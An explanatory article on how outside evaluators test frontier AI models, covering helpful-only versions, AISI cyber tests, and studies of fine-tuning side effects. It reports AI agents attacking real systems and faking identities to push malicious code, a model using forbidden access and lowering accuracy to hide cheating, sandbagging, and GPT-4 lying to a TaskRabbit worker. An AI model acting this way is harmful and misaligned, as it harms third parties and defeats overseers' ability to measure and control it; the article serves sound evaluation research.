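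GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this kind of activity. A tester with the released product might therefore have learned whether the safeguards worked, but not how often the model would try to attack without being asked, which is what the test measured.

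The exact attack rate is less certain than the difference between the models. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A clear "no" might have produced fewer attacks. AISI's main concern was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

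On 1 December, AISI published a test of how well the newest models could attack a network when told to. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and again disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

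The network was small, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the institute did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

These arrangements involve quite different versions, although a headline could describe all of them as "without safeguards".

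| Who had access | Model | Description of the version | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology and chemistry red teamers | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Helpful-only | Little, though it still refused a few tasks |
| CAISI | Models from several developers | Reduced safety guardrails | Which safeguards, and how far the developers reduced them |
| AISI, simulated supply-chain attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber classifiers off | How much the model's refusal training affected the results |
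| AISI, Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards disabled | Whether "safeguards" included refusal training |
| Trusted customers | Claude Mythos | Without safeguards | Which outer safeguards remain; Mythos 5.1 still refuses most malicious requests |

### The dispute over British access

In April 2024, AISI announced that Britain and the United States had signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them.

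AISI said in a letter that September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI before the American tests. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

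Formally, the request concerned only who tested first. But if the American review lasts until the release date, the British institute, AISI, has no time to test beforehand. Once a model is public, AISI can use it like any other customer, with the safeguards on, but it would need the developer's cooperation to test a less restricted version. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the policy covered every model, it did not always prevent the institute from testing early.

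On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google was not in Politico's story, so his example did not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing new models again.

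AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December, suggests that OpenAI gave the institute access to the model, although it does not show how early. In a speech reported by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations. He also warned that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". No law guarantees AISI's access, and the American government has shown that it can interrupt that access with a request.

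### Theft and misuse

The danger of sharing a helpful-only model depends mainly on where its weights are stored. Evaluators who send requests to the developer's servers never hold a copy, and the developer can close an account if someone steals the password.

An evaluator could also misuse the access. Charnock and colleagues describe someone using a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack, which they consider an extreme case. Zero Energy shows why the risk still deserves attention. A model that can take over a defended network for a few hundred dollars would be valuable to a criminal, even if real networks prove harder to take over.

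Deeper access creates further risks. Evaluators who can see the probabilities of individual tokens may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. White-box access could, in some circumstances, let them recover some of its weights. Test records are also sensitive, because they may contain working jailbreaks or detailed answers about dangerous viruses. An evaluator who works for several developers could also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

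Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. They recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each evaluator needs, logs of everything evaluators do and, for the most sensitive work, tests on the developer's premises. Other industries already use such measures with outside auditors. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a leaked audit file mainly harms the company that owns it, while a leaked helpful-only model could harm people with no connection to the developer. Monitoring can also conflict with an evaluator's independence, especially when a government wants to keep its questions secret.

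### Tests that reached real systems

The models themselves caused the best documented harm from outside testing so far. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access, as a real attacker would have, and disabled their cyber classifiers. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

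In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages and account details that agents in later runs found and used. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI said that some actions had limited real-world effects but that the most serious attempts had failed.

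According to The Indian Express, Narayan stressed that the public could not use the versions AISI had tested. This is some comfort to users of the released models but not to the maintainer, who had to deal with an unrestricted version without agreeing to take part in any test.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, however, had reached the internet by accident in tests run by a contractor, Irregular. In Anthropic's case, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but an error in the test environment left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a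 platform for sharing models, during an internal test, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented every incident.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The work took about two months, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing could then resume. On 23 October, AISI followed up with an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack.

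Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests. It resumed them on 31 August with new conditions for organisations that test models with "reduced cybersecurity safeguards" (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*). Testers must isolate their computers, keep them off the internet by default, check the set-up beforehand and watch the model throughout the test. Anthropic also added a classifier that detects escape attempts and stops the test.

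These conditions make tests safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the high success rates there don't depend on online help. The set-up error in that test did no harm, because the whole network was simulated. It is still worrying, because it happened after the security overhaul and was the kind of mistake that had let models reach real systems a few months earlier.

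### How widely should developers share unrestricted models?

Charnock and colleagues argue that better access would help evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities and, with more time to repeat tests and learn about the model, raise fewer false alarms. Governments and the public should also find it easier to trust results from people outside the company. The argument is strongest for experienced evaluators who send requests to a model on the developer's servers, since the developer can log their use and withdraw access.

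Publishing a helpful-only model for anyone to download is a bigger step. Zhao and Dong, who did this with their Jinx models, argue that AI companies use such models in important safety research that outsiders cannot check or extend without versions of their own. They suggest that researchers could use the models to generate harmful examples for training classifiers, or compare a safety-trained model's answers with those of a version that never refuses. Researchers could also study how the two versions differ internally, or place the helpful-only model in a group of agents as an uncooperative member.

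Zhao and Dong consider the risk small because they think the open-weight models of 2025 were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They call Jinx a "laboratory toy" and say that nobody should offer it to ordinary users. But once people have downloaded the weights, Zhao and Dong have no practical way to enforce that rule.

Their first claim has also weakened over time. In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer figure holds, people could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, and someone would probably remove its refusals soon after.

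Given that prospect, defenders of Jinx can also reply to critics that a ready-made version adds little danger if outsiders can remove the refusals anyway. By the same reasoning, it adds little for researchers, who can follow the same method. A finished download most helps people who lack the skill or computing power to make one, including both students and criminals.

For small models with little dangerous knowledge, the benefit to students probably outweighs the risk. The same reasoning does not extend to a helpful-only version of a leading closed model, because publishing it would give everyone something they could not otherwise make. Requiring registration would not reduce that risk much. The Apertus project, for example, records that each person who downloads its models has accepted the rules on use, and can send them updates, but a dishonest person can accept the rules too.

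A developer could instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that a helpful-only version would answer every request but with less knowledge of the most dangerous subjects. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found the filtering effective, although further training might undo its effect. It is unclear how well the result carries over to language models, which are trained on much broader data.

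For the most capable models, it is better to let more qualified evaluators use helpful-only versions on the developer's servers, for weeks instead of days. More evaluators would also mean more chances to set up a test environment wrongly, so access should depend on both a group's expertise and its ability to contain the model. AISI needed two months and the help of Britain's cyber security agency to meet its own new standard. A university laboratory would probably struggle to meet that standard for agent tests with hacking tools, but could much more easily put written biology questions to a helpful-only model without tools or internet access.

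## Does a helpful-only model measure the released model faithfully?

Giving evaluators more time with a helpful-only model is worthwhile only if the results also apply to the released model. Testers assume that removing refusals changes what a model is willing to do but not what it can do. If they are right, and the helpful-only version scores 70% on a biology test, the released version could also score about 70% when someone gets past its safeguards.

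The assumption has held up well on multiple-choice tests, where the accuracy of the Llama 3 models barely changed without refusals. But answering multiple-choice questions takes little besides knowledge. In a long session with an expert, or a task that runs for hours, the result also depends on whether the model challenges bad ideas, sticks to the plan and tries as hard as it can. Training that removes refusals could change any of these habits.

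Willingness and ability are also hard to separate inside a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weights that contributed most to harmful answers in small open-weight models, between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of all weights. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. But when the researchers also removed the models' refusals, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. A model can therefore retain knowledge of a subject, no longer refuse, and still fail to write the answer. Ordinary safety training doesn't delete weights this way, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

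### Five helpful-only models

The most direct test of the assumption is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from two training programmes for safety researchers, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. It covers Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One is Jinx-32B, from the set Zhao and Dong published, and the other is a Qwen 3.5 model whose refusals were removed by refusal ablation.

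Most of the five helpful-only models complied with almost every harmful request. Sonnet 4.5 was the main exception and often refused, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did too. Refusals lower capability scores, as they do in a released model, but they are easier to overlook in a helpful-only model because testers expect it to answer everything.

The researchers also questioned the models after they had complied, and Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and disowned their answers as inappropriate. In a test with one question and one answer, this regret doesn't affect the score because the answer has already been given. Anthropic reports similar behavior in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model with its safety training intact. In five runs of one task, the model submitted a complete answer and only then declined on ethical grounds, which did not lower its score. Regret is more likely to lower the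 score in a long conversation, because a model that disowns one answer may well give weaker answers afterward.

Four of the five models, all except Sonnet 4.5, tended to support users who expressed delusions. This habit would hardly affect results on a question set with fixed answers, but it could push a human trial in either direction. A model that agrees with everything will let a novice carry on with a bad plan, which makes the novice's work worse, but the novice may still rate the model as very helpful. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 complained of a similar habit, which Anthropic thought was probably stronger in the helpful-only snapshot than in the final model. Helpful-only training is a plausible reason for the difference, although the snapshot was also earlier than the final model.

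The models' answers about Chinese politics are the clearest case where a refusal hides something other than plain knowledge. Alibaba trains Qwen not to answer questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. With reasoning turned on, the researchers counted how often each model refused such questions or gave the party's version of events.

| Model | Refused or gave the party's version | Gave the party's version |
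|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, original | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 after refusal ablation | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Jinx-32B | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The original Qwen 3.5 refused 21% of the questions. After refusal ablation it refused none, but the share of answers that repeated the party line rose by 24 percentage points. Removing the refusals had exposed a second trained habit, so a tester who marked these answers for accuracy would still have underestimated what the model knew. In a single informal report, a commenter on the study described a related effect. After refusal ablation, the model was more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, although a probe of its internal activations indicated that it still had the right answer.

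Another defect is that most of the helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) required them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. This makes a capability test easier to run because it keeps refusals out of the score. But it also means testers can't use these models to find out how well a released model obeys a customer's safety rules.

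### Misalignment and sandbagging

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In one experiment, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, and the model then suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training a model to comply with harmful requests might have a similar effect, since it also uses many examples of bad behaviour.

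Jinx appeared misaligned when asked eight open-ended questions. It often recommended dangerous or criminal acts and wrote that it wished for world domination. Occasionally it invented a system prompt instructing it to "ignore human laws and values". The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers that were milder and much rarer. In these, it usually wrote that it wanted fewer restrictions or safety filters so it could help people better. The Qwen model with ablated refusals also showed some misalignment.

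It is hard to say whether misalignment raises or lowers a capability score. A model that gives its user harmful advice will do worse at the user's task, even if the task is itself harmful. But a grader looking for alarming answers may mistake a more extreme suggestion for a more capable one.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, can only lower a score. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a model receives a goal, reads information suggesting that a high score will interfere with that goal, and then does simple arithmetic. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the safety-trained version. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their safety-trained counterparts, or less.

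The written reasoning of the two versions of Opus 4.5 partly explains the difference. The safety-trained version often identified the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This looks more like excessive obedience to the system prompt than a plan of its own. Most capability tests don't assign a goal that conflicts with a high score, so the effect on ordinary results is probably small. The finding is still unwelcome for evaluators, who use helpful-only models to avoid underperformance, because a deliberate arithmetic mistake is much harder to notice than a refusal.

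### Can better training repair the defects?

Developers have not published how they trained most of these models, so the researchers couldn't trace the defects to a cause. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the helpful-only version as having its safeguards "trained away", which suggests that the company first trained that model to refuse and later reversed that training.

The researchers therefore made their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They began with plain anti-refusal training, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the models comply with harmful requests, and mixed in maths problems to preserve general ability. This method reproduced many of the same defects, and misalignment generally increased as training went on.

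Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliant answers. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the compliant answers probably caused the misalignment.

The amount of misalignment also seemed to depend on which of three models wrote the answers to the same prompts, although the researchers describe these experiments as cursory. A commenter who had spent a week on similar tests found that plain, neutral answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. If that result holds up, a developer could reduce the problem with little effort by changing the tone of its training examples.

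Skipping safety training did not reliably prevent refusals or misalignment. The researchers taught several base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths conversations, but some still often refused harmful requests. Adding anti-refusal training often caused more misalignment in a base model than in one that had already learned to refuse.

A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and trained models on questions and answers about it. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. They wanted a model with a consistent character that complies because complying is part of that character.

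| Problem | Anti-refusal training alone | With character training |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Some, generally increasing during training | Less |
| Regret after complying | Very common | Less common, and very rare with synthetic documents |
| Helping when told to refuse | Common | Less common |
| Censorship in the Qwen models | Less than in the originals | Less still |
| Agreement with delusions | Common | Still common, despite training against it |
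| Sandbagging | No comparable increase | Significantly more with synthetic documents |

The increase in sandbagging is the most awkward result for using this method in capability tests. The models with the most consistent character were also the most likely to underperform deliberately, reasoning that doing the arithmetic well would hinder their assigned goal. Occasionally they underperformed without an assigned goal, having made one up, such as getting deployed. A developer could therefore remove the regret and the strange answers but end up with capability scores that are too low.

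The researchers also checked whether the new training had merely hidden the misalignment until something triggered it. They gave the models harmful requests, then asked questions designed to reveal power-seeking. Models trained on the synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned but remained much less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. Turning off the models' reasoning had a clearer effect, bringing back more of the misalignment and other problems. An evaluator who turns reasoning off to save money may see noticeably different behavior.

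### OpenAI's 7% result

The side effects can be limited, as they were in OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues tested it on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They judged 7% of its answers misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

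OpenAI had trained this version to provide insults and self-harm instructions on request. It also provided them to people who hadn't asked, but only in a few areas, and the researchers found no general misalignment. Its score can't be compared directly with the results for Jinx or Sonnet 4, because the prompts and graders were different. Still, the difference from Jinx is large enough to suggest that severe misalignment is avoidable. A fault confined to a few subjects should have almost no effect on a test of virology or hacking.

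Testers who fine-tune a helpful-only model to bring out its skills can make its misalignment worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on ordinary human-written data, or on examples of cheating in coding tests, the misalignment rate rose to as much as three times its original level, though the bad answers were still mostly of the same few kinds. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data left the rate about the same or reduced it.

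Training on deliberately wrong advice made the helpful-only GPT-4o broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version. But when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. This shows that two versions of a model can respond differently to the same training. It doesn't predict the effect of training by testers who want a high score, because they reward correct answers.

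### Why propensities do not carry over

A capability result can carry over from the helpful-only version to the released model because both have much the same knowledge. But their propensities differ by design. OpenAI measured its 7% on a special version of GPT-4o, so the figure does not show how often ChatGPT gave such advice. A tester who measured sandbagging only in the helpful-only Opus 4.5 would have greatly overestimated it in the safety-trained version.

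The differences extend well beyond harmful requests. The fine-tuning study included conversations in which a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something unrelated. Safety-trained models almost always expressed sympathy before or after answering, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. Nobody had intended to train them out of expressing sympathy. Such side effects varied so much among the five models that a tester can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount.

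Evaluators have to test a version that still has its safety training to find out whether a released model will deceive users or attack systems without being asked. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic arranged for outside evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

A helpful-only model's propensities matter to the people who work with it. If the model tends to seek fewer restrictions, it is a poor candidate for access to live hacking tools, regardless of how the released model would use them.

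### Skills that neither version shows

A helpful-only score can also be too low for reasons unrelated to removing refusals. Later training can add skill, as it seems to have done for GPT-4 before its launch. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so no single snapshot represented the model at its best.

Poor elicitation can hide skill in both versions, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. Suppose a helpful-only model and its released counterpart both solve 30% of a set of hacking puzzles. A tester might conclude that refusals don't lower the score and that 30% is the model's true level. But if both versions lacked a tool they needed, each might solve 60% with it.

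Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that evaluators would miss it before release. The company judged that the model was "clearly under-elicited", to a degree that undermined its confidence in the results, and it had no alternative test ready. This shows that even a developer with full access to its own model can fail to get a useful measurement.

### The check of 1,000 transcripts

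Anthropic looked for refusals and sandbagging in the tests of dangerous capabilities it had already run on Opus 4.6. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from the final model, a helpful-only snapshot, and two partly trained snapshots. If a test had a helpful-only run, the company sampled only from that run.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered these. It also gave a general score for anything strange or worrying. A researcher then reviewed the grader's findings wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score was at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

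A model might also hold back without writing that it is doing so. If it started to do this partway through training, its scores would fall, so Anthropic looked for tasks on which a weak result from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) beat a strong result from a later one (the 70th percentile). Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition:

- On three weapons tasks, later safety-trained snapshots refused more. The helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly.
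- Two related AI research tasks were close to their maximum score and open to cheating, and even the worst snapshot did well on them.
- On one hacking task, the model behaved oddly when it had a short context to work in, and the problem did not affect its success rate with a longer one.
- On two other weapons tasks, later snapshots did worse although they rarely refused.

The three tasks with refusals support the use of helpful-only models, because the hidden ability reappeared once the refusals were gone. The hacking task is a good example of under-elicitation that a helpful-only version would not have fixed. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the results on the last two tasks and, after a brief investigation, attributed them to harmless variation in behaviour. They might instead reflect some skill that the model lost in later training, but too much changed between snapshots to blame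 safety training in particular.

Anthropic has repeated the transcript check on later models, including Opus 5, for which Anthropic sampled fewer transcripts.

| Model | Transcripts | From a helpful-only version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000 | Some | No explicit sandbagging |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1,000 | 597 | 20 flagged, none from the helpful-only version; one possible case of sandbagging |
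| Claude Opus 5 | 850 | 500 | 18 flagged; no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results |

In the possible case in Mythos Preview, the model had to make predictions from data and used access it was not supposed to have to find the correct answers. It could have submitted almost perfect predictions, but chose a slightly worse set because the better set would look suspicious. It lowered its accuracy deliberately, but did so to hide cheating, and the worse set was still well within the passing range.

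In 16 of the 18 flagged transcripts for Opus 5, the model found a way to get more points from the grader but decided against it because that would be gaming the test. Declining to game a test lowers the score but makes it more accurate.

The results for helpful-only versions are reassuring, particularly the 597 biology transcripts from Mythos Preview, none of which were flagged. They suggest that the sandbagging seen in the arithmetic experiment is rare when a test doesn't set the model's goal against its score. The rate they can rule out depends on how much sandbagging the grader detects. If 0.3% of all transcripts contained sandbagging and the grader detected every case, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in 20. If the grader detected only a tenth of the cases, the check would find none just as often even if 3% of transcripts contained sandbagging.

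The grader may not catch everything. It can judge only what is in the transcript, and Anthropic accepts that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model never stated its intention. The company thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing about it, but is less confident about future ones. Long transcripts also reach the grader in pieces, and in the Mythos Preview check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook part of a run for an incomplete submission.

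The named graders for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also came from the same family as the models they graded. In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked models to score the safety of another model's behaviour and sometimes told them that Claude had produced it. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism towards Claude in three of the four variants. Even a fair grader could share the blind spots of the model it grades, because Anthropic trains both.

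Researchers reviewed only what the grader had flagged, so their review couldn't catch sandbagging that the grader missed. Anthropic could measure the grader's miss rate by adding transcripts of known sandbagging to the sample and counting how many the grader flags. The models trained on synthetic documents in the fine-tuning study could supply those transcripts.

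## Why can an early tester's impression differ from the formal finding?

Evaluators look for sandbagging because it could make their scores too low, but their findings can also differ from an early tester's impression for more ordinary reasons. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 by re-enacting visits to the dentist, expected it to transform the economy. OpenAI's specialists asked it about weapons and reported that its answers were often vague and sometimes wrong. Both could be right, because they tested the model on different tasks. In other disputes, the two sides had used different versions of the model.

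### Different versions under one name

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which means setting up copies of itself on new servers and getting the money to keep them running. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of the model, but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune them.

ARC's researchers told the model it was running on a cloud server and that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. It could run code, use a browser, reason in writing and pass tasks to fresh copies of itself. The researchers first had it write plans and judged whether the plans could work. They then took it through individual steps, such as renting a server, by running each command it produced and adding the result to its prompt. When it failed, they sometimes corrected the mistake to see how close it had come to succeeding.

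The exchange that drew the most attention involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve one. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

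ARC found overall that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating. In this exchange, a researcher was copying the messages into the chat, ready to take over if the worker had a bad experience. Somebody who knew only the exchange could easily miss this and conclude that GPT-4 was almost ready to operate on its own.

That finding was also less certain than it looked. OpenAI concludes in the overview of the GPT-4 system card that "the current model" is probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. Later in the card, it acknowledges that a reliable judgement about the released model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. By launch, OpenAI had improved the model in some areas where weaknesses had held earlier versions back.

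The same team, which later became METR, returned to the question with a fixed set of 12 tasks. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one harder task, an agent had to use a fake email and website to steal the password of a university student who had volunteered, and it made several crucial errors.

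GPT-4-launch completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early. OpenAI's later training had therefore improved some of the skills ARC set out to measure, although OpenAI had not trained the model to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues still thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not fine-tune these models would get close to autonomous replication. This supported ARC's first conclusion, but the original test could not have established it for the released model.

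OpenAI ran into similar trouble when it released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. On some benchmarks in the system card, o1 scored lower than o1-preview, the version it replaced. The analyst Dylan Patel asked publicly what the company had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the scores came from an earlier snapshot that was worse at following instructions. He insisted that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

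Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), objected that OpenAI had published the snapshot's results under the name of the finished product. He realised this only after drafting a long review. He asked the company which results came from the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer. Roon explained that OpenAI now had to write these reports very often, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. This is a weak defence, because a safety test of a less capable snapshot cannot show that the stronger model people will use is safe.

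Mowshowitz's complaint and Bowen and colleagues' finding that the o1 report came closest to their standard can both be true. If a company publishes results with and without safeguards, but both come from an older snapshot, readers can still underestimate the product's capabilities. Users who found o1 more capable than its system card suggested were probably right.

### An alarming answer may add little

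An early tester who asks a helpful-only model how to make a weapon learns whether it will answer, but it takes an uplift trial to find out whether the answer is useful. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes such a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students who had taken at least one university biology course.

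OpenAI randomly gave half of the students and half of the biologists access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The students used the standard model, while the biologists used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so it was helpful-only in this respect. They worked at a secure site, without their phones and with a supervisor watching.

Each person had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks. An expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

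| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness | Conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | Research-only, without refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points | About 1% |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 points | 0.41 points | About 10% |

None of these gains was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI chose. The company compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both students and biologists, for a total of 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would make two or three of them look significant. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result counted as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 trials.

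The conclusion depends on that choice. In a footnote, OpenAI notes that the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. A strict correction makes researchers less likely to report effects that do not exist but more likely to miss real ones, which OpenAI points out is usually the worse mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities. Even without the correction, the trial could detect only very large effects, because it had about 25 people in each arm. The result therefore leaves the question open, and OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", is slightly stronger than the data support.

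The biologists gained more than the students, but the table can't show how much of the difference came from having the unrestricted model. The biologists also knew more biology, asked more detailed questions and were better placed to use the answers. The students did spend a fair amount of time trying to get around the refusals. To separate the effect of refusals from that of expertise, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to people with the same training.

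The gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers rather than better research. A person who pastes them in will record details that someone searching the web may have found but not bothered to write down. The research-only version wrote even longer answers, and in one example it listed 18 items where the standard model listed 10. OpenAI found no sign that access to the model saved time, although the GPT-4 red team had found that the model could shorten research by hours.

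OpenAI was also surprised by how much its participants found without any model. A quick search turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for dangerous agents. This largely explains why an early tester can be shocked by an answer that adds very little to what a would-be attacker could already find.

### From written plans to a laboratory

Producing a working virus takes much more than a good written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience did the practical work themselves. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

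The tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants first learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Participants had no instructions and had to choose chemicals from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

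Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly split in half. One half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they were released.

These models ran without their safety classifiers, but they were probably not helpful-only, because Hong and colleagues don't mention any version without refusal training. Refusals may have mattered little, because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials. The same models might have helped much less with openly dangerous requests.

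| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Keeping cells alive, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Keeping cells alive, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

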